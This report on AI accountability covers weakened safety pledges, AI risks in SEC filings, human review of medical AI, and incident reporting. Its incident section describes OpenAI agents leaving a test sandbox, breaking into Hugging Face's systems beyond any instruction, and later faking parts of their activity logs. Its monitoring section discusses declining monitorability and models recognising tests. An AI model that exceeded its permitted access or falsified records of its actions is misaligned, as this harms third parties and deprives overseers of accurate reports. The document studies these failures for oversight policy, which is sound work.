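
### Changed commitments

A company can also escape accountability by changing a promise before anyone holds it to the original. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic replaced its pledge with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do.

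A serious argument for making such promises conditional is that if a careful developer stops alone, it may fall behind less careful ones and leave the world no safer. The institute's reviewers reply that if every company waits for the others, none of them ever has to stop.

A conditional promise has to state its conditions, because otherwise nobody can show that a company has broken it. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option of slowing or pausing development if their main competitors did the same, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. The institute points out that the proposals do not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would judge.

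SB 53 makes large developers justify material changes to their frameworks, but promises outside the framework can disappear with less notice. Between 2024 and 2026, according to the institute, the same four companies reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. A dated public record could cover all of a company's safety promises. One entry might read (again invented):

> 3 March 2026. We used to promise to stop training any model that reached our upper threshold until its safeguards were ready. We now promise to stop only if at least two of the five developers listed below have publicly agreed to do the same. We changed this because we think stopping on our own would not reduce the overall risk. Our chief executive made the decision, and our head of safety advised against it. No current model has reached the threshold. The old wording is available here.

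Few companies would willingly publish the sentence about the head of safety, but without it readers might assume that the company's experts supported the change.

The index's grades warrant some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential and had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. The index gives OpenAI an overall C in its table but a C+ in its text. But the findings about weakened pledges do not depend on the grades, because anyone with the old and new versions of a framework can compare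 them.

*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary safety commitments on 29 September. If each company copied its commitments into a public record now, readers could easily see any later changes.

### What companies tell investors

Companies with shares listed in the United States already have to account for their most significant risks in an annual filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, 2025) explains that false or incomplete filings can lead to action by the SEC, private lawsuits or criminal charges. The filings might therefore be a good source of information about the harm AI does.

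*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 9,001 AI incidents with 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. The incidents come from three public databases and cover January 2016 to September 2026. The study sorts both the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities and disinformation. For each incident, it checks whether the company's filings already mentioned that type of risk when the incident began, and whether the company disclosed the risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident in a separate one.

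Most of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the SEC. Only 1,901 had suitable filings both before and after.

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed that type of risk in its filings both before and after the incident. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet didn't mention a matching type of risk in its filing before or after.

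The companies' filings had disclosed the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, which include errors, breakdowns and attacks on AI systems. They had done so for only four of the 169 incidents (2%) involving what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms: disinformation and surveillance, damage to the supply of reliable information, and concentration of power.

Coverage has improved overall. The share of incidents whose type of risk was disclosed neither before nor after the incident fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content that affected whole groups or society at large, the undisclosed share fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. But for social system harms, it barely changed over the same periods, from 99% to 96%.

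Companies that only deployed an AI system had disclosed the type of risk involved before 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that only provided one. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products. Such warnings can leave out risks specific to AI, such as a provider changing the model without telling the deployer.

### How good is the matching?

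AI models did most of the sorting. On a sample of 100 incidents, agreement between the main model's labels and a human's was 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also had two models check whether the filing described the harm in 94 incidents they had counted as disclosed before and after. Each model found that it did in 89 of them.

Nearly half of these matches relied on very general sentences. For example, Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a match for a chatbot that made things up in long conversations. A stricter test would find fewer matches, so the study probably overstates how well the companies did.

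The 2% figure depends heavily on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they used seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the share of social system harms that went undisclosed fell from 98% to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counted as a warning about damage to public information. When any mention of any AI harm counted, the share fell to 33%, compared with 20% for system failures. The gap appears in every version of the test but is much smaller in the most lenient one. The finer division seems fairer, since a warning about inaccurate answers would not have helped a Turkish editor foresee losing her readers.

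The databases rely on news reports, so they over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. The study also leaves out companies that do not file with the SEC, such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Companies only have to disclose risks that matter to their investors, so an undisclosed risk does not prove that a company broke the law.

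### Four incidents in 307

In the peer-reviewed study *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) applied a stricter test by checking whether companies told investors about the incident itself. They matched 307 incidents from one of the same databases to 21 listed companies and searched each company's filings from the 12 months after each incident.

The companies specifically disclosed four of the incidents (1.3%). For three more, they reported only a lawsuit or investigation that followed. For another 278, the filings contained general language about the same kind of technology or harm, but only 84 of these covered both. The filings contained nothing relevant about the other 22.

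The few incidents that companies did report involved money or legal proceedings. Zillow disclosed charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported $478 million related to restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI appeared in a filing, even as a lawsuit.

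The exact count is slightly uncertain. A second reviewer disagreed with the classification of all three lawsuit-only cases, and Chincholikar and Chawla later moved one of them to the specific disclosures, making five. They also read every relevant filing for 40 of the remaining incidents and found no missed disclosures, but with so small a sample, up to about 7% of the remaining incidents could still have had one. The main result is hard to doubt, though, because Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported just 33 of 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

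Readers should not rely on a securities filing to learn whether a company's AI has harmed anyone. Companies preparing a filing should check whether anything they say "may" happen has already happened. A warning that an AI agent may expose customers' data can mislead investors if an agent has already done so, and the SEC has brought cases over similar wording about data breaches.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

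Companies may also mention risks outside their filings. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined annual reports, AI policies and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. The sample included all of the top 100 and a random 100 of the next 900. Any public statement recognising that one of the same 24 risks exists or is relevant counted as an acknowledgement.

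Of the top 100 companies, 32 acknowledged none of the risks. Among the top 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a 95% interval of 54% to 70%. The estimate counts each of the 100 companies in the random sample nine times, because each represents nine companies of similar rank. About 65 of the sampled companies must have acknowledged none, since 32 + 9 × 65 = 617, or 62% of 1,000.

This figure can be consistent with one that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, that 72% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 named AI as a material risk in 2025. The two seem to conflict, but Saeri's sample is worldwide, and a company can tell investors that AI is a risk because competitors may use it better, without acknowledging any of the 24 risks.

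The top 100 included 13 developers of general-purpose AI. Eleven of them (85%) acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, or AI systems pursuing unintended goals. With so few companies, one more acknowledgement would have raised the 15% to 23%. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed and discuss misalignment at length in their system cards. The result therefore reflects large technology companies in general more than the developers of the most capable models.

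Saeri and colleagues also compared the risks that companies acknowledged with the judgements of 272 experts. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that experts considered most severe than other risks. None of the top 100 companies acknowledged the concentration of power, or the risk that competition will lead companies to neglect safety.

Readers cannot tell whether a company is addressing a risk just from whether the company mentions it. Of the top 100, 71 described at least one measure to reduce AI risks, but they rarely explained which risk it was for. A hospital that learns its supplier has "an AI governance committee" cannot tell whether the committee has ever discussed missing allergies. Companies can fix this by putting each risk and the measures against it in the same row of a table.

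The researchers propose that all large companies report on a short common list of risks, then add the risks their industry is vulnerable to and those their role makes them responsible for. A bank that deploys AI agents, for example, would report on AI-enabled cyberattacks, fraud, and problems caused by agents interacting. This would make companies easier to compare without asking each one about all 24 risks.

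### Risks to investors and risks to others

In American securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold shares. The materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. Suppose a company with revenue of $100 billion has a 2% chance of losing $50 million in a lawsuit over its chatbot. The expected loss is $1 million, or 0.001% of revenue, so most investors could reasonably ignore the lawsuit, even though the people harmed by the chatbot could not.

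Some people think companies should disclose only financially material AI risks. Others favour double materiality, under which a company also discloses significant harm to other people, even if it never costs the company anything. The EU's sustainability reporting rules take this approach, though none of their ten topics is specifically about AI.

Supporters of the narrower rule can argue that serious harm usually comes back to the company as fines, lawsuits or lost customers, so investors will hear about it anyway. Filings are also written for investors, who can punish a company for misleading them. That threat works partly because courts know roughly what "important to investors" means. "Important to society" is much vaguer, and a nervous company might list every imaginable harm.

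Something similar happened with cybersecurity warnings, according to research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues. The warnings used to be associated with later breaches, but after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies gave them whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the association weakened. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer making a similar point about a proposed national database of AI incidents. He said disclosure mandates can backfire by producing information of little use, and preferred focusing on critical incidents.

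The best argument for double materiality is that some harms never affect the company's finances. A person who suffers discrimination or a breach of privacy may be able to sue or complain to a regulator, but there may be nobody with a legal claim when disinformation damages an election or a change to a search engine deprives newspapers of readers. If criminals use AI to run fake advertisements on a social network, the victims lose their money, while American law largely shields the network from liability for what others post. A company that reports only financially material harms might never report these.

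The evidence fits this argument, since companies disclosed the fewest risks where individuals had the least power to make them pay. But Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them, so they cannot rule out that some undisclosed harms were financially material and the companies failed to report them. In that case, stricter enforcement of the existing rule would help more than a new one. Company size also explains some of the nondisclosure. Amazon had disclosed the type of risk in advance for only 8 of 150 incidents, perhaps because no single incident matters much to such a large company.

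Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, suggest a more modest reform. The SEC would explain which AI incidents are material, giving examples such as major outages, systematic model failures and errors that require a company to compensate or help many customers. They base this on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which requires a company to report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Companies would probably report more incidents in their filings, but the reform would not help the Turkish newspapers, because materiality would still depend on what matters to investors.

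Another way to make companies disclose a harm is to fine them for it. If a regulator can fine a company for damaging public debate, the damage becomes a financial risk that investors will want to know about, so the existing disclosure rule covers it. This keeps filings focused on investors, but it depends on a government defining the harm and being willing to impose the fine.

On balance, the case for telling the public about harm to others is stronger than the case for including it in securities filings. A filing written for both investors and the public may serve neither well. A company can report harms to its customers and to society in a separate public document, such as a system card or an annual safety report, organised by who could suffer the harm. The same executives should approve both documents and check them against each other, because the company will have to explain any risk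 that looks grave in one and trivial in the other.

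## How to report oversight

An executive can answer for an AI system's mistakes only if somebody notices them. Companies often reassure readers that there is "a human in the loop". That phrase could describe a doctor who reads every prescription before it reaches the pharmacy, a doctor who looks through a few of them each Friday, or even an engineer who has a stop button but no way to see when to press it.

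An AI system made by Doctronic has been renewing prescriptions in Utah since December 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time anyone in the US had given an AI clinical authority "without human oversight". In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle described the same pilot as having "doctors in the loop", though he added that the AI was "still doing all the work". According to TechTarget, physicians review every recommendation the AI makes in the pilot's first phase.

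The physician named on a prescription may not have made the decision to prescribe. Drug Topics (2026) reports that in later phases the AI will decide alone, but the pharmacist will still see a Doctronic physician listed as the prescriber.

### What to state instead

A reader needs seven facts to judge how much protection human review gives. The hospital might state them like this for its summary tool (the details are invented):

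| What to state | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|
| Which decisions people review | Every discharge summary, but not the short notes for changes of shift |
| When they review them | Before the summary enters the patient's record |
| Who reviews them | The ward doctor on duty, who may not have met the patient |
| How much time they have | Typically 50 seconds a summary, for about 30 summaries a shift |
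| What they can do | Correct or reject a summary without asking anyone |
| How often they overrule the tool | They corrected 3% of summaries in October and rejected 1% |
| What they miss | They found 130 of 200 errors that we planted as a test |

The first answer shows that nobody checks the shift-change notes. The hospital may have decided that those notes matter less, but a patient could be harmed if one of them omits an allergy.

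The time doctors spend checking summaries is easy to measure and often too short. If carefully comparing a summary with the original notes takes four minutes, checking 30 takes two hours, but a doctor who spends 50 seconds on each finishes in 25 minutes. The hospital should also find out whether doctors can reject summaries in practice. A doctor who may reject any summary, but then has to write a new one at the end of a long shift, will probably reject very few.

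The overrule rate means little without the tool's error rate. Doctors who change 4% of summaries may be catching nearly every error or hardly any. If pharmacists check a random set of summaries before the doctors see them and find errors in 5%, the doctors are catching at most four in five errors; if they find errors in 20%, the doctors are catching at most one in five. A falling overrule rate could mean that the tool has improved or that the doctors have stopped reading the summaries.

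Planted errors directly measure how many errors reviewers miss. In this example, the doctors found 65% of them, with a 95% interval of 58% to 71%. The hospital has to plant the kinds of mistakes the tool really makes, because doctors would easily spot an implausible error, such as a pregnancy due date in a man's summary. It should not tell the doctors which week the test will run. It should also have someone remove any planted error the doctor misses before the summary reaches a patient's record.

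The hospital should then update its safety case, which assumed that doctors would overlook 10% of omitted allergies. If they overlook 35%, an omission could get past both the doctors and the prescribing software in about one summary in 7,000, instead of one in 25,000.

### Why reviewers agree with the machine

A reviewer who has the time and authority to disagree with an automated system may still accept its wrong answer, which psychologists call automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and put each one into a standard category for how suspicious it looked. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. All of the suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, and 12 were wrong for the remaining 40.

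| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half the images right when the suggestion was wrong. If a hospital disclosed only that "a qualified radiologist reviews every result", the statement would be true of all three groups and would not show how often radiologists catch wrong suggestions.

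The experiment has limits. It compares wrong suggestions with correct ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. They also knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answer. But hospitals and AI companies count on reviewers to catch the machine's errors, and these reviewers missed most of them.

This makes agreement between doctors and an AI hard to interpret. Fierce Healthcare reports that the system's recommendations generally matched the physicians' judgement in the first five months of the Doctronic pilot. That is encouraging, but the sample was small and the physicians work with Doctronic. If they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, some of the agreement could be deference. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has started an independent review.

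A company can distinguish doctors' own agreement with an AI from deference to it by having them decide a random share of cases before seeing the AI's recommendation. This takes longer than approving a recommendation, but a few hundred cases are enough. The company can then publish both rates of agreement. If doctors agree with the AI 98% of the time when they see its answer first and 90% when they don't, deference probably explains much of the difference.

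### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah approved a second kind of pilot, in which Nolla Health's AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Doctronic's system may only renew existing prescriptions. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, and human review becomes lighter as the number of patients grows.

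| Patients | What the physician does | What this can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Stops a bad prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Corrects a bad prescription, perhaps after the patient has started using it |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Shows whether the system is making too many mistakes |

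This is already far more informative than "a human in the loop", because a patient who knows her place in the sequence can work out whether a doctor will see her prescription before she uses it. Lighter review makes some sense here, since the wrong acne cream usually does less harm than the wrong heart drug.

Patient numbers alone are a weak reason to relax the review, though. By the rule of three, the true rate of bad prescriptions could still be about 3% after 100 prescriptions without one, and about 0.6% after 500. A company running such a pilot should publish what the physicians found in each stage and say in advance what result would delay the next stage or bring back the earlier one.

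The last stage is the hardest to describe honestly. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 prescribing decisions a week, 10 of them bad, and a physician checks 50 chosen at random. (These figures are invented, and Nolla's may be very different.) Each bad decision has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all ten are left out is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the physician has only about a 40% chance of seeing even one.

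That assumes she recognises every bad decision she checks. If she recognises half of them, her chance of finding one falls to about 22%. Even with perfect judgement, she would have to check about 260 decisions a week to have a 95% chance of finding one.

She would probably find at least one bad decision within a month, since the chance that four weekly samples in a row contain none is about 0.6⁴, or 13%. By then 40 patients would have received a bad prescription, and on average she would have reviewed two of those prescriptions. A weekly sample can reveal that a system has a problem, but it protects very few patients. The company should not tell patients that "doctors check our prescriptions" when it means a sample of this size.

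A company can learn more from the same 50 checks by concentrating on risky cases, such as patients who are pregnant or take several other drugs. It should then report those results separately from the results of a smaller random sample. Otherwise readers might mistake the error rate among difficult cases for the rate among all patients, or vice versa.

A disclosure has to specify what it is counting, because even detailed accounts of a review can conflict. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Doctronic's physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, reports that they check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%. If there were ten classes and each patient had one renewal,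 the second version would require 2,500 checks in advance, ten times as many as the first.

### Developers' use of their own models

When an AI developer uses a model for its own research, there may be nobody outside the company who can notice a problem, whereas patients and pharmacists may notice a bad prescription even when no physician does. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that progress in AI has outpaced several oversight practices, especially as risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model.

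California and New York require large developers to send the state confidential summaries about the risks of internal use, and the EU's Code of Practice asks for a description of how a company uses its models. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that neither California's law nor the Code specifies which facts to give, and they propose a list of questions.

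Charnock and colleagues are interested in models that do "privileged" work, meaning work that shapes the developer's research or its essential systems, whether or not the public can also use those models. Examples are writing training data, testing other models and maintaining the computers that models run on. Other researchers usually limit the term "internal deployment" to models that only the developer can use, which Charnock and colleagues think leaves out too much. A public chatbot that also writes code for training its successor could put a flaw into that successor as easily as a secret model could.

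Their questions fall into four categories.

| Category | Example questions | Risks of answering | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking? What share of internal computing do they use? | Reveals plans to competitors and may push them to go faster | Give regulators the details first and publish them after a delay, or publish only broad measures |
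| Usage | What tasks do the models do? Do they work unsteered for minutes, hours or days? | Reveals methods of working and may attract criticism | Publish a summary and give the details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards are in place, and how has the company tried to defeat them? | Could expose weaknesses to an attacker or to the model itself | Describe safeguards broadly in public and share the rest through secure channels |
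| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? Who has access? What will it do about worrying behaviour? | May reveal poor management and discourage the company from looking for faults | Keep some outside reviews confidential |

Some disclosures carry much less risk than others. Charnock and colleagues distinguish methods that shape how a model behaves, such as training it on written principles, from safeguards that catch particular violations. Describing the training rarely helps anyone get past a safeguard, so a company has little security reason to withhold that description from the public.

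Competitive secrecy is harder to deal with. The research organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it described what kinds of evidence were missing. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which they wouldn't if Anthropic had only published its own short summary.

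Requiring a company to publish every fault it finds may discourage it from looking, because finding faults would be embarrassing. Confidential reviews reduce this risk, but the public learns nothing from them. As a compromise, the company could publish how often it tested its safeguards and who did the testing, and report the faults only to the regulator. The public could then see if the company had cut back on testing.

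Charnock and colleagues recognise that answering everything would be a burden, and name four disclosures to start with:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- what safeguards are in place for internal models
- what share of changes to the systems that train frontier models a human expert reviews, and how

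The last is the closest to the hospital's measures of human review. It also has the most obvious potential to embarrass a company, and an appendix to the paper suggests that it may belong in private reports to regulators. Publishing it would be better, because a company could disclose the share without revealing anything about how its training works, and a drop from 95% to 60% in a year would be important news.

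One recommendation is to publish a new report whenever a company's internal use of its AI models changes significantly, or every 90 days if it doesn't. Adding a section to a system card would be less work, but companies publish system cards when they release a model, and a company could use a model for internal research for a year without releasing anything related to it. The 90-day report can be short if little has changed.

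The proposal depends on companies answering truthfully. Charnock and colleagues seem optimistic in thinking that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could count against them later. A developer that lets its models work with little supervision may gain months on its competitors, and outsiders without access would struggle to show that its answers were wrong. The questions are still worth asking because a specific false answer is much riskier for a company than a vague true one, but outside auditors will have to check some of the answers.

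### Google DeepMind's 88%

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This partly answers the question about usage. The company used the figure to help argue that AI was not significantly speeding up its research as a whole, which is the first finding on the subject in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The second is that AI is taking over some parts of the research "but humans remain involved".

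The 88% is a real disclosure because it gives a number and a unit, and anyone can ask for the same figure next year. It also corrects an impression that other figures might give. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's statement in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval. Someone who heard only that might think people had little to do with three quarters of the work. Both figures can be true, because an engineer can decide what a program should do, let an AI write it, and then ask for changes.

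The 88% has a serious gap as a measure of oversight, though, because steering or contributing to a change is different from checking it. An engineer who types one sentence of instructions has steered the change, even if she never reads the result. An AI could also write a change without help and a careful expert could then read every line, so people may have reviewed all of the other 12%, or none of it.

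The figure also counts every change equally, so a corrected spelling mistake in a comment counts as much as a new rule for choosing training data. There would be little to worry about if most of the 12% were minor repairs, but even 1% would be a lot if it included changes to the software that monitors other models. The percentage also doesn't show how many changes nobody steers. That number can grow quickly as AI makes it easier to write code, even if the share stays the same.

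A version written to answer these questions might read (all the figures are invented):

> In September we made 40,000 changes to our code. People wrote or steered 35,200 of them (88%). Engineers read 3,900 of the other 4,800 before they took effect, and nobody read the remaining 900. Our rules do not allow unread changes to the systems that train or monitor models, and an audit of the 900 found two that broke this rule. We have reversed both. In June, 400 of 31,000 changes went unread.

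This version is less comfortable to publish because it includes two violations and shows that unread changes more than doubled in three months. It also doesn't measure how carefully people read the 35,200 changes they had steered. But a regulator can use it to see where to look, which isn't possible with the 88% figure.

The company's later statements make a consistent measure more important. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview published on 29 November in which Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. By this he meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. A month earlier, the lab had reported no significant acceleration.

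Both statements could be true. AI may help with many parts of the work without making the whole go much faster, because people still have to wait for experiments to finish or decide what to try next. The situation may also have changed within weeks. But a reader can't tell which explanation is right, and the statements had different audiences, since one was part of a safety assessment and the other explained the lab's success. A company can avoid this problem by giving the current value of the published measure whenever an executive makes a new claim on the subject.

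### When models become harder to monitor

People cannot read everything that thousands of AI agents do, so developers increasingly use other AI systems to monitor the agents and alert a person when something looks wrong. A claim of human oversight then depends on how well this monitoring works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent monitorable to the extent that somebody can catch it when it does something undesirable.

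The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that make monitoring possible in its tests of frontier models before release. In December 2026, researchers there reported that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A company can therefore keep the same monitoring system, run it just as carefully, and catch a smaller share of what goes wrong each time it adopts a new model, even if monitoring still works.

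"We monitor all our agents" tells readers how many agents are monitored, but they also need to know what share of problems the monitoring catches. The number of problems found doesn't show this. Suppose a company's monitoring catches 90% of serious misbehaviour, and the company reports nine cases in a quarter. About ten cases probably happened. If the monitoring catches only 45% with the next model and the company again reports nine cases, the true number has doubled to about 20, but people outside the company see the same count.

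A company should publish the share of staged problems that its monitoring catches, with the date of the test and the model involved, as the hospital does with its planted errors. It doesn't have to describe the problems or how the monitoring works, since those details could help someone evade it. It should repeat the test for every new model that it uses internally, because the previous model's result may overstate the share of problems that the monitoring would catch with the new one. Staged problems may also be easier to catch than real ones, particularly if the model recognises the test.

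Taylor and colleagues count both tracking agents as they work and investigating what they did afterwards as oversight. A company that is becoming less able to track its agents as they work can partly compensate by keeping better records for later investigations. So it is useful to disclose how long the company keeps records of its agents' actions, and whether investigators could use them to reconstruct a week of one agent's work.

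Finally, the company should say what it will do if its monitoring gets worse. For instance, it could promise that if it catches fewer than 80% of staged problems, agents will no longer work overnight without a person on duty, and an expert will again read every change they make to the training systems. The company should set this limit beforehand because the models that are hardest to monitor may also be the most useful, and by the time monitoring gets worse, many people in the company will already depend on them.

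## How to report incidents

When monitoring catches an AI system doing something it should not, the company has to decide whether to tell anyone outside. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, and a near miss is one in which it could have but did not. If the hospital's summary tool leaves out a penicillin allergy, the omission is an incident if the patient is given the drug and reacts to it, and a near miss if a pharmacist spots it first.

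A company should decide in advance which events count as incidents, when the reporting period starts, whom to tell first, what to report, what evidence to keep and when to tell the public. In 2026 several AI companies had to make these decisions during an incident.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards off, but nobody had told the agents to attack another company. The timeline draws on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and two accounts OpenAI published on 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

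| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training use the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to a test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI's responders |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes an internal service offline. It resumes testing on 7 July | OpenAI's incident leaders. On 6 July OpenAI tells the maker of the service's software about a flaw |
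| 11–13 July | Agents enter parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible | Law enforcement, users and the public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | Neither company knows the source |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests | OpenAI's responders |
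| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence of its agents' involvement and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first statement | The public |
| 10 August | A California official says the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold | Legislators and the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full account | The public |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, a possible victim, seven weeks after one of OpenAI's teams saw the first signs of trouble. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not understand the significance of the agents' earlier activity. The company now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

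Reporting therefore failed inside the company first. OpenAI has since set clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like this would probably have stopped the test on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, because the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real.

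### What counts in California

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which the California Legislature defined as any of four events:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
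- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The Hugging Face incident caused no known deaths or injuries and far less than a billion dollars of damage, which rules out the first three. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the conditions of the fourth and finds it unclear whether the incident meets them.

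They were unsure about the deception condition because in July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local reports that outside investigators later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes this condition easier to meet now.

The law also excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. The exclusion also applies only to the fourth kind of incident, so if a developer lost control of a model during a test and someone died, the developer would have to report it.

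Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy. The law lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen. But the incident would also have to show that a disaster, such as one with more than 50 deaths, had become materially more likely. Arnold and Llerena think a breach that did so little harm is far removed from such an event, but OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world.

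Snow's conclusion is defensible, but a careful company could have reached the opposite one. When in doubt, a company should file a report, because the form requires very little information and a large developer that fails to file a required report can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

A more basic problem with the definition is that a company may need a long investigation to establish whether a model deceived it or whether catastrophic risk has increased, yet reporting is meant to start such investigations. The definition of the first kind of incident could also delay reports. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer might not have to tell the state until somebody got hurt.

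The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. This is reasonable, because AI companies suffer ordinary phishing attacks and laptop thefts, and an office that receives thousands of such reports may miss a serious one. The governor's spokesperson added that the state designed the law to change as threats evolve.

At present, however, the office is more likely to receive too few reports than too many. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition, which New York and Illinois also use. In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the reporting system would ensure that "severe or high-risk events" were tracked and addressed. The attack on Hugging Face was surely a high-risk event, even though it did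 little damage.

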